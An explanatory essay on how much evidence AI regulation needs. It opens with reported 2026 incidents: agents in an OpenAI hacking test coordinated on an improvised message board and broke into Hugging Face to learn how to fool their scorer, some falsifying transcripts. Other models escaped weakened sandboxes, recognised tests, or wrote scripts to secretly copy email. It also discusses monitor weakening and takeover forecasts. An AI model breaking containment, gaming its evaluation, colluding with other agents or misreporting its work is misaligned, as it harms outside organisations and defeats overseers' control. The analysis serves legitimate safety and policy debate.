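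Good test results are hard to interpret when a model may have recognised the test. Anthropic put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment that should keep an agent away from other systems. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 also said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. The improvement could come from better training or from better recognition of tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagreed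 in October over which of these explained why models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better.

Developers can check a clean test result against what a model does in actual use, where it has fewer cues that it is being tested. But this requires good monitoring. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind AISI's December post, finds that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

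### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is at the strong end of the ranking because it affected a real company and nobody designed it as a demonstration. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed outside account of how the agents behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

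OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test called ExploitGym and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through an improvised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 later joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

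Early reports, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* from late July, attributed the break-in to a search for the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed the scorer would also check whether they had used the permitted method. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the effort gained them nothing.

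Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks mentioned on the message board were among those 198.

The agents' reasoning is more troubling than the motive. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined because they thought it would help the group. Of the 533 agents already established on the message board, more than 90% soon took part, although a few refused on ethical grounds. At least 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all of them small trials as far as the investigators could see. Greenblatt writes in a summary that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer, but the falsified transcripts would still mislead a person who read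 them.

The investigation had serious limits, most of which the investigators describe themselves. OpenAI set the dates it covered, and nearly all the material came from July 7 to 13. This left out similar behaviour in training since May and the agents' later takeover of some of OpenAI's own systems. The agreed questions did not include whether the break-in was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators could not run the main model, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of computing credit from the company.

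They also had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. Some LessWrong commenters concluded that the investigation should not be called independent. Their complaint about the terms is fair, but it weakens some findings more than others. A company that can edit a report has no obvious reason to leave in an embarrassing falsehood, so the finding that hundreds of agents knowingly went beyond their task is fairly reliable. The report's failure to find large-scale falsification is less reliable. Wijk and colleagues also warn that their AI analysts may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

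### Why observers read the break-in differently

The break-in is very strong evidence that agents can cooperate on a large scale without anyone arranging it, which a reasonable person could have doubted before July. If agents needed someone to arrange it, 1,200 of them from separate test runs would hardly have organised themselves. The break-in is also strong evidence that a leading developer can fail to notice what its agents are doing. The attack on Hugging Face took place between July 11 and 13, and OpenAI's security alert came on July 19. Some OpenAI staff had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not know what it meant.

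The break-in is weaker evidence that future AI systems will escape human control for good. One would expect incidents like this before such an escape, but one would also expect them if the main causes were impossible tasks, poor containment and missing monitors, all of which a company can fix. OpenAI had run the agents with fewer safeguards than its products have. When it later repeated the hacking test with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses, it found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI has an interest in that result, and the outside investigators did not examine its safeguards. Even so, one cannot use the break-in to estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary products.

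The investigation left Cotra much more alarmed. In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she writes that the break-in feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating known six months earlier, when single agents edited test files. She expects that within six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Such agents might conceal themselves better, so she is not sure there will be another warning this clear.

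Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, reasons similarly in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, written in September (Amodei, 2026). He grants that the incident is easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But he worries that in six to twelve months, a group of agents with the same inclinations and greater abilities might be able to take over computers across the entire internet. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but Amodei also acknowledges that less severe incidents have happened at his own company.

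Both are forecasts based on an incident. The incident is strong evidence about what agents did in July, but the claim about next year also depends on how fast capabilities grow and whether developers correct the agents' inclinations in the meantime. Readers can therefore accept every fact in METR's account and consistently reject the forecast.

Other observers focused on the circumstances. Several LessWrong commenters blamed the test, because impossible tasks are well known to make agents cheat, and wanted developers to stop using it. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the recent incidents a serious reminder of the risks and recommended strong safeguards, live oversight and established security practice. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* quotes Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable, who objects to the word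 "rogue" as "a dangerous way of deflecting blame". On that view, the break-in is mostly evidence that companies were careless. It can also be evidence of a dangerous tendency in the models, because better containment would have stopped the attack without removing the agents' willingness to carry it out.

How much people learn from a warning also depends on what they believed beforehand. Someone who had always expected agents to behave this way would have learned little from seeing them do it, and could be just as worried as Cotra without having changed their mind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models only slightly, from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the summer's incidents. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" and slowed some of its research.

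### Repeated warnings and independent ones

In February 2026 the computer scientist Stuart Russell told a conference in Paris that AI systems were giving off "flashing warning signals" that should prompt policymakers to act, according to The Straits Times' *AI triggering ‘flashing warning signals’, researcher says*. In November he said that significant loss-of-control events were already happening, as the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports. The later warning had much more evidence behind it, but a minister who had heard several such speeches and seen no catastrophe follow might well have paid it less attention.

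Some of that discounting is justified, because a source that raises the alarm about almost everything will also raise it when there is no danger. If the test in the example flagged 60% of safe models instead of 20%, a flag would raise the probability of danger from 5% to only about 7%. Discounting a warning because earlier, less capable models did no harm is less justified. A year without disaster is some evidence about the models in use that year, but much weaker evidence about models with new capabilities.

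Warnings also lose force when each one is only slightly worse than the last. In Anthropic's biology tests of Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. The result did not trigger Anthropic's higher biology threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agreed with that decision but wanted to know what number would have triggered the threshold, and doubted that this kind of testing would catch a sudden jump in advance. A company that compares each model only with the one before may never see a rise large enough to alarm it. Comparing every model with the same fixed level avoids this problem.

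Several independent warnings can be much stronger evidence than one. In the worked example, one flag raised the probability of danger from 5% to 19%. A second flag, from an equally good test whose errors are unrelated to the first test's, would raise it to about 52%. If the second test is just the first under a new name, the probability stays at 19%. Most real pairs of warnings fall between these two cases.

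A good way to tell whether a later warning is independent of an earlier one is to ask whether it would still have appeared if the earlier one had been a mistake. Fifty newspaper articles about Hugging Face count as one warning, because they would all be wrong if the original account were. The OpenAI and METR reports are only partly independent, since METR worked from data OpenAI supplied and OpenAI drew on METR's findings.

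AISI's *Incident Report* describes another incident from the same month. On July 28, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a hacking test of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The developer, the tester and the model were all different this time, so a fault at OpenAI can't explain this incident. But it too happened in a hacking test with some safeguards switched off, and AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. Together, the two incidents are good evidence about agents in loosely controlled hacking tests, but much weaker evidence about agents that book flights or answer email.

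Counting incidents can therefore mislead. TechRadar lists two disclosed by Anthropic and one each by Meta and Google, but in multiple cases the same Israeli testing firm, Irregular, was evaluating the agents. Some of the incidents may share a cause, so they may not amount to separate confirmation from three companies. METR wants companies to log such events systematically and investigate the worst of them. If the logs recorded who ran each test, what the task was and which safeguards were on, outsiders could tell which incidents shared a cause.

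By that standard, a minor event can be worth more than its size suggests. In November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. OpenAI suspects, but isn't sure, that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. If so, its cause was different from that of the break-in, and researchers can learn more from it than from another escape from a hacking test.

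## The case for waiting and the case for acting early

People can agree on how strong a warning is as evidence and still disagree about whether a government should act on it. In AI policy, this disagreement usually appears as a debate about "evidence-based" policy. The phrase spread in 2024, when California was considering SB 1047, a safety bill for the most advanced AI models. The governor later vetoed the bill. Everyone in the debate supports using evidence, but they disagree about what a government should do while it has little.

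*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) set the standard that both sides now quote: if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", then "the evidence of the associated AI risks should meet a high evidentiary standard". The seventeen signatories, mostly university researchers, feared that a major law could do more harm than good if its drafters did not understand the risk.

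They didn't define "highly committal", so an opponent can apply the phrase to almost any bill. But the rest of their statement supports early action more than the quotation suggests. They thought transparency requirements would help researchers analyse risks, and they wanted early warning systems as soon as possible because much riskier models were likely to appear soon. They also proposed a blueprint that matches conditions, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, to possible policy responses. An article in Transformer, an AI policy publication, points out that this closely resembles an if-then commitment, a promise to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability.

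Much the same group returned to the subject in *Science* in July 2025 and focused more on what governments can do in the meantime. They recommended that governments encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, and protect outside researchers who study models in good faith. They also noted that fiscal, climate and disaster policy already use if-then protocols, which let people work together on a response even if they disagree about when the evidence will appear. Rishi Bommasani, the lead author, told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that policy can help produce evidence faster, so that a shortage of it doesn't paralyse governments.

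Few people in this debate now want governments to do nothing until the science is settled. The argument for waiting is still worth setting out in full, because each of its premises is partly true.

### The argument for waiting

Premise 1: Nobody can estimate the probability of an AI harm that has never happened.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can justify a probability of human extinction from AI to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but no past event is similar enough to extinction caused by AI. The second is to work from a theory. Astronomers can estimate how often a huge asteroid will strike because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how size relates to frequency, but nobody has such a theory of technological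 progress and government. The third, and the only one left, is the forecaster's own judgement, backed by a good record on other questions.

These judgements vary widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, after participants had spent months trying to persuade each other, the median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median for superforecasters, people trained in forecasting methods, was 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least a hundred times lower than that.

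A good forecasting record doesn't show whom to trust on rare risks, either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never gives a figure below 1%. This forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the habit affects only one forecast in a hundred and barely worsens the forecaster's score under the usual scoring rules. Under one common rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that this forecaster is worse than one without the habit.

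They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. In their view, a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that nobody can reliably estimate the risk of extinction, and a minister who defends a ban by citing a 10% chance of doom is relying on a guess. But it doesn't follow that the risk is low. One reader of their essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, they cannot be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, let alone that restrictions would probably increase the risk, as the essay also claims. The reader added that policies should still do some good if the risk turns out to be high.

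Regulators can make many decisions without settling the odds of extinction, such as what safeguards to demand for a model that breaks into well-protected computers. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as scores on capability tests, because those questions come up often enough for a forecaster to build a track record.

Premise 2: Nobody knows how much risk AI adds to the risk from existing technology.

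Marginal risk is the risk a new technology adds to those that already exist. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argues in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk. Governments have spent decades developing rules that already apply to every computer system, and he argues that a new technology needs new ones only if it brings a new class of risk, as the early internet did with worms that spread by themselves. He gives two examples of AI fears that he says came to little. Many people called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, but companies have since run far more powerful models for years with minimal effects on security. Others predicted that deepfakes would skew the 2024 US presidential election, but Casado had not seen one meaningful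 example.

Marginal risk is the right thing to ask about, and OpenAI also asks about it through its "net new" criterion. Casado would leave the rules unchanged until the answer is known, but the companies hold the models and much of the data, and a company that benefits from the existing rules has little reason to hurry the research.

GPT-2's harmlessness is also weak evidence that later models, which can do much more, will be safe. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle Challenger, which had nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it. Engineers neglected the safety warnings partly because of that record.

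In December 2024, Casado could fairly say that most talk of marginal risk was hypothetical. The Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's Astra have since shown that AI adds to the risk of hacking, since no search engine could break into a company's computers. Nobody has measured precisely how much risk it adds. Casado's objection has more force for biological weapons, where test scores are harder to interpret.

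Premise 3: Early rules miss their target and then stay in force.

In the notes to a podcast with Casado, a16z complains that even the definition of AI is unstable. The firm adds that uncertainty about regulation discourages companies from releasing open-source models, favours rich incumbents over startups, and pushes developers towards Chinese models. It invests in startups, so it has an interest in this argument, but others agree with parts of it. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was "no solid evidence" behind the computing-power thresholds in American and European rules.

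The history of tobacco shows that an early rule can entrench a mistake, though here the mistake was protecting people too little, which is not what a16z fears. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the governor requested after the veto, describes the first US regulation of cigarettes, which from 1966 required each packet to carry one line saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Cigarette companies had lobbied for that line in place of a stronger warning, and they fought a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on the packet. Weak federal rules then overrode tougher efforts by the states.

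A lack of rules can also become entrenched. Engineers designed the internet's basic protocols for a small, trusted community, and by the 1970s researchers were warning about poor security. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released a program meant to count the machines online. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5–10% of all connected computers within a day. The government prosecuted Morris, but the weaknesses remained, and millions of people then built on top of them.

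Rules can change after they are adopted. The California report gives the examples of building codes, which change as engineers learn more about earthquakes and fire, and pesticide rules, under which regulators re-evaluate products as the science develops. Some rules do stay fixed, which is a good argument for review dates but a weaker argument for having no rules.

Premise 4: The evidence will arrive in time.

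The argument for waiting depends on proof arriving before the disaster, though people who favour waiting seldom say so. If proof comes only with the disaster, a government that waits for it has decided to accept the disaster.

Experience with AI gives the premise some support. The Hugging Face break-in did little damage, investigators learned a great deal from it, and OpenAI changed its research practices within weeks. AI models' hacking skill has also improved in steps, with tests along the way.

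However, governments need time to act on evidence. The Transformer article warns that if lawmakers wait until a model crosses a danger line before they start, legislation could take another 24 months. In February, the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about 34-fold in 24 months (2 to the power of 24/4.7). Even simple measures can take years. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the US government did not require belts in new cars until 1968.

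Some harms may also occur without a smaller incident first. An engineered virus could cause a pandemic the first time anyone released it. According to Omni's *AI-forskaren*, the Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg believes that once an incident is too big to ignore, it is probably too late to intervene. That is too pessimistic about harms that build up gradually, but it seems right about a pandemic.

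The arguments for delaying new AI rules until research has measured the risk count against bans and other measures that are expensive and hard to withdraw, but not against reporting rules, which would help supply the missing evidence.

### The argument for acting early

Premise 1: Some harms cannot be reversed.

One reason to act early is that a government can repeal a bad rule but cannot bring back people who died in a pandemic. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues add that a harm can be predictable before anyone has seen it, just as nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know what it would do. They cite the Stern Review, a British study of the economics of climate change. It estimated that unchecked warming could cost 5% of GDP every year in the long run, and up to 20% counting wider damage, while cutting emissions would cost about 1%. If the gap is anything like that large, it is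 easy to justify acting before the science is certain.

But Stern had climate models to work from, and nobody can produce such figures for AI. Acting can also cause irreversible harm. If a rule delays a tool that diagnoses cancer better than doctors, some patients who would have lived will die. Casado emphasizes benefits like these, and anyone who argues from irreversible harm has to count them too.

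Narayanan and Kapoor compare a further problem to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal hell outweighs everything else. If human extinction is bad enough, a tiny probability of it outweighs every other concern, and the evidence no longer matters. The premise can justify acting on less than proof, but not acting on every danger someone can imagine.

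Premise 2: The available evidence is biased towards what is easy to measure and what companies choose to disclose.

In February 2023, Microsoft launched Bing Chat, an AI assistant that sometimes threatened its users. According to Casper and colleagues, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, because doing so was not in its interest. Such limited disclosure was fairly typical. In a 2024 transparency index used in the California report, 14 developers averaged 31% for disclosing how they reduce risks and 15% for disclosing the effects of their models in use.

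Some AI problems are harder to study than others. Developers can fairly easily notice when a model insults an ethnic group and train it to stop. Subtler prejudice, in the ideas a model associates with different people, is harder to detect and often survives the training. Casper and colleagues also cite a study which found that many tests meant to measure whether models are harmless mainly measured how capable the models were. A government that acts only on existing evidence will therefore neglect some problems because they are hard to study.

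Bias can also lead AI researchers and forecasters to overestimate the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and that forecasters overlap heavily with people who already worry about extinction. But bias in the evidence doesn't show how large the risk is, so the sensible response is to find better ways to measure the risk.

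Premise 3: Companies have used calls for more proof to delay action.

By the early 1950s, several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and in 1954 the American Cancer Society reported a death rate 52% higher among smokers. That year, cigarette manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed how uncertain the science was, while privately funding research that confirmed the harm. "Doubt is our product", one executive wrote. The US Surgeon General did not formally link smoking to lung cancer until 1964. Lawsuits eventually forced the companies to release their documents, and a 1998 settlement committed them to pay an estimated $200–240 billion over its first 25 years.

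Oil companies behaved similarly. A 1968 report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade body, linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future warming with 63–83% accuracy, but in public the company called such projections speculative. An engineer told the institute's internal task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Six months later, in 1980, the institute published a booklet that played down the climate risks of burning more fossil fuel.

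The ozone layer is a more hopeful case. Industry again asked for more evidence, but scientists had predicted the damage before anyone detected it. Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who explain that this prediction led people to check. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol to cut production of the chemicals responsible. People who favour waiting can point out that the evidence arrived in time, while those who favour acting early can answer that researchers found it by looking for a harm nobody had yet proved. Both are right, so the case is a good argument for letting research begin before there is proof of harm.

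Some of the people who now ask for more evidence about AI have money at stake, as the tobacco companies did. Casper and colleagues found that five of the seventeen signatories of the 2024 statement had ties to for-profit companies that the statement did not list. One was Meta's vice-president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI businesses. A note added in October 2024 acknowledged that some affiliations were missing but didn't list them. Casado has been more open about his interests. Fortune (2024) quoted him as saying, "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias". He added that he should have a voice in the debate but shouldn't drive it, as he had over the California bill.

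Someone with a stake in the outcome can still be right, and AI companies differ from tobacco companies in an important way. The tobacco and oil companies demanded proof that they already had in their files. AI developers know more about their models than outsiders do, but there is no sign that they are hiding a reliable estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues do not claim that AI companies share the motives of tobacco or oil companies, and they note that many AI companies have published thresholds that are supposed to trigger safety measures.

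Hindsight also distorts the historical cases. People who write about tobacco and climate change know that the harm was real, so waiting always looks foolish in their accounts. We can't tell whether early action is usually wise without also studying cases where people acted early and the feared harm turned out not to be real.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) tries to supply examples of needless precaution. The agency, an EU body, had published a first volume in 2001 on hazards such as asbestos and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Every case in that volume was a missed warning. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution, but no suitable ones emerged.

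In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched more systematically. They checked the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed people from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Most came from a handful of works, several by critics of environmental regulation.

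They counted a case as genuine only if it met two conditions. A government had to have taken regulatory action against the suspected risk, and scientists had to have since established with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk was not there. Four of the 88 passed:

- **Southern corn leaf blight:** fearing heavy losses to a crop disease, the United States planted too much corn in 1971.
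- **Swine flu:** the US government ran a mass vaccination campaign in 1976 against an epidemic that never came.
- **Saccharin:** US regulators acted in 1977 against a sweetener that they wrongly believed caused cancer in people.
- **Food irradiation:** US authorities were slow to allow a treatment that kills germs in food.

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks. One was acid rain, which a 1996 government assessment found had damaged spruce and fir forests high in the mountains of the eastern states. Critics had said it posed little or no threat to American forests. The science was still unsettled for about another third, including the long-term effects of mobile phones. The rest included scares that no government had acted on and precautions that had reduced one risk while creating another.

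Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced and should not stop governments from taking warranted precautions. Their work shows that critics of regulation often cry false alarm too soon, but not that false alarms are rare. The 88 cases are ones that critics called false alarms, not a sample of all the times a government acted on a warning, so four out of 88 is not the rate of false alarms.

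The definition also makes it hard for a case to count as a false alarm. Since a third of the cases remain unsettled, it is fairer to compare the four false alarms with the roughly thirty real risks, which means about one in eight was false. Even that figure leaves out precautions that themselves caused harm, which make up much of critics' concern.

The Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of the precautionary approach, makes a similar complaint in an article for Cambridge Network. It objects that a scare doesn't count as a false alarm unless a government regulated in response, and it calls the confidence rating a subjective judgement. Its examples include the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Hansen and Tickner exclude that scare because no regulation followed, but it still did serious harm. Frightened parents didn't have their children vaccinated,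 and some of those children caught dangerous diseases.

Acting early did harm in the 1976 swine flu campaign. Early that year, a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of a virus that experts thought might resemble the one behind the 1918 pandemic. The government decided to vaccinate the whole country, and more than 40 million people were vaccinated. The virus never spread widely. The government stopped the campaign in December after some recipients developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that the response led to some deaths and diverted resources from other health risks.

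The decision was not foolish, because influenza spreads fast and a vaccine takes months to make. But injecting the vaccine required more evidence than producing it. The government could have produced and stored the vaccine after one outbreak, then waited for a second before vaccinating healthy people. If the virus had then spread quickly, people would have died because of the delay. As it turned out, waiting would have prevented the injuries and wasted only some vaccine.

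AI has not yet had a false alarm of this size. The closest case is probably GPT-2, whose full version OpenAI withheld for about nine months in 2019 for fear of misuse. The widespread harm it feared did not follow the release. The precaution delayed some research but did little lasting damage. An order that kept a much more useful model off the market for years could do far more damage.

### What the two camps still dispute

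Some of the people who argued for a high standard of evidence in 2024 now put most of their effort elsewhere. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation in November and set out the view behind it. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects more than its capabilities will. AI may speed up drug discovery, for instance, but clinical trials will still take years unless someone reforms them. Narayanan and Kapoor developed this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet.

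They treat superintelligence as possible but do not assume it is coming. They take seriously the idea that AI could automate AI research, and they plan to test regularly how well AI agents do open-ended research, partly to get early warning of such automation. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced.

For policy, they want to reform institutions and make society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. For example, hospitals could protect their computers well, and companies could check who is ordering materials for making viruses. Such measures are useful whether or not the attacker uses AI, so a government can justify them without knowing how likely an AI catastrophe is, unlike measures that make sense only if the risk is large.

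The weakness is that slow institutions hold back AI's benefits more than its harms. A hospital may need years to adopt a new tool, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need to wait for anyone to adopt them. Resilience depends on the same slow institutions, so defences will arrive late if hospitals take a decade to secure their computers while hacking skill doubles every few months.

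The main dispute left between the camps is probably whether evidence will appear before serious harm does. People who think harm will build up as AI spreads through the economy can reasonably expect to see evidence first, but people who think a single model could do enormous damage soon after its developer builds it cannot count on that. Nobody can settle the question by looking at the past, because few earlier technologies could act without a person using them.

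The camps also disagree about who has to prove their case. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on anyone who wants to restrict freedom. Advocates of acting early can reply that developers expose the public to a risk it never agreed to, so developers should have to show that the risk is small. The field is too immature for either side to prove much, so whichever side has the burden will usually lose. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect restrictions on AI development to make catastrophe more likely, but the evidence for this is no better than the evidence for the estimates they reject.

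Casper and colleagues and the signatories of the 2024 statement agree on more than the tone of the debate suggests. Both want incident reporting, more testing and more openness from developers. To find out whether someone who asks for more evidence means it, Transformer sensibly suggests asking what evidence would be enough and what should happen when it arrives. The signatories proposed a blueprint that would answer both questions but left it for later work.

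They also left open which policies are "highly committal". The term surely covers a ban on training larger models but not a duty to report incidents. A law that gave outside testers a month with every advanced model before its release is harder to classify. A developer racing a competitor would call it a serious restriction, while someone worried about pandemics would call it the least a government could do. The two could agree on every fact about the model and still disagree about how much evidence would justify the law.

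## How much evidence an action needs

Simple arithmetic can narrow this disagreement, because the evidence a measure needs depends on a few quantities that people can argue about one at a time. Suppose a government fears that criminals will use a new AI model to attack hospital networks. It could order the developer to sell the model only to vetted customers. The figures are invented:

- **C**, the cost of the order: $1 billion in lost sales and lost usefulness.
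- **L**, the damage the attacks will do if the fear is justified: $100 billion.
- **e**, the share of that damage the order averts if the government issues it now: one half.
- **p**, the probability that the fear is justified.

If the government never acts, its expected loss is pL, the probability times the damage. If it acts now, it pays C for certain and still suffers the damage that the order fails to avert, so its expected loss is C + p(1 − e)L. Acting now is better than never acting when

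p > C ÷ (eL)

Here that is 1 ÷ (0.5 × 100), or 2%. A one-in-fifty chance of saving $50 billion is worth $1 billion, so the order can make sense even if the fear is very probably groundless.

But governments can also wait. Suppose that in six months investigators will know for certain whether criminals can use the model this way. If criminals can, the government will issue the order then. Some attacks will already have happened, so the order will avert 40% of the damage instead of 50%.

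| Choice | Loss if the fear is justified | Loss if it is groundless |
|---|---|---|
| Never act | $100 billion | Nothing |
| Act now | $51 billion | $1 billion |
| Wait six months, then act if the fear is justified | $61 billion | Nothing |

Compared with acting now, waiting saves $1 billion if the fear is groundless and costs $10 billion if it is justified. Acting now is therefore better when 10p is greater than 1 − p, which means when p is above 1/11, or about 9%. If f is the share of the damage that later action would avert, the general rule is to act now when

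p(e − f)L > (1 − p)C

At a probability of 5%, the order is better than never acting but worse than waiting, so someone who compares it only with never acting will act too soon.

Acting now requires less evidence if the developer is about to publish the model's weights. An order to vet customers achieves little once anyone can download the model, so suppose that acting in six months would avert only 10% of the damage. Waiting would then cost $40 billion if the fear is justified, and the probability needed for acting now falls to about 2.4%.

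The required probability also depends on whether the government can undo the order. Suppose again that the harm is slow, but that most of the developer's customers would come back after a false alarm, so that 80% of the cost is recoverable. A false alarm then costs $200 million, and the required probability falls from 9% to about 2%.

| | None of the cost recoverable | 80% of the cost recoverable |
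|---|---|---|
| Slow harm (later action averts 40%) | 9% | 2% |
| Fast harm (later action averts 10%) | 2.4% | 0.5% |

The danger is equally bad in all four cases, yet the probability that justifies the order varies by a factor of about 18. The speed of the harm and the reversibility of the measure deserve at least as much attention as the severity of the harm, though debates about AI rules tend to concentrate on severity. Speed and reversibility are also often easier to estimate. In the earlier example, a flag from a test raised the probability of danger from 5% to 19%. A government using this table would issue an irreversible order before the test only if the harm were fast, but after a flag it would issue the order whether the harm were fast or slow.

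### What waiting is worth

Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the idea in 1974 for decisions about wild land, and Claude Henry did so independently the same year. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates it using the example of a tract of land that its owner can preserve or develop, now or later. Development is permanent, but an owner who preserves the land now can still develop it later, after learning more about what each use is worth.

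An analyst who simply plugs in the average value of each future use treats the later decision as if the owner had to make it today. Option value is what this leaves out:

option value = E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

E stands for expected value. The first term is the average result if the owner learns the truth before choosing, and the second is the best average result if the owner has to choose without knowing it. The difference is never negative, since the owner can ignore useless information, and it does not depend on the owner disliking risk. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, including himself, used the cruder method anyway.

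In the hospital example with slow harm and a probability of 5%, a government that waits six months and learns nothing would then issue the order, with an expected loss of $4 billion. If it learns the truth first, its expected loss is $3.05 billion, so the option value is $950 million. This exceeds the $500 million in expected damage that the delay adds, so waiting is better, but only because the government learns something.

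That condition is hard for an immature science to meet. If there is only an even chance that investigators will have the answer in six months, the probability that justifies acting now falls from 9% to about 4.8%. If they are certain to learn nothing new by then, it falls back to 2%, because there is no benefit to waiting. People who want governments to wait for the science should therefore be able to give some reason to expect results in time. This is another reason to fund research early, since a good study makes waiting more worthwhile.

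Some critics of AI regulation argue for waiting without testing their assumptions. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an article on whether international law obliges states to regulate AI, quotes one such critic, McGinnis, who sees "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risks now. The argument is that the threat is not imminent, so delay would make regulation only slightly less effective, and that regulators will probably know more later. Either assumption may be true of a particular danger, but both need evidence, and the hacking incidents of summer 2026 make it harder to defend the claim that the threat is not imminent.

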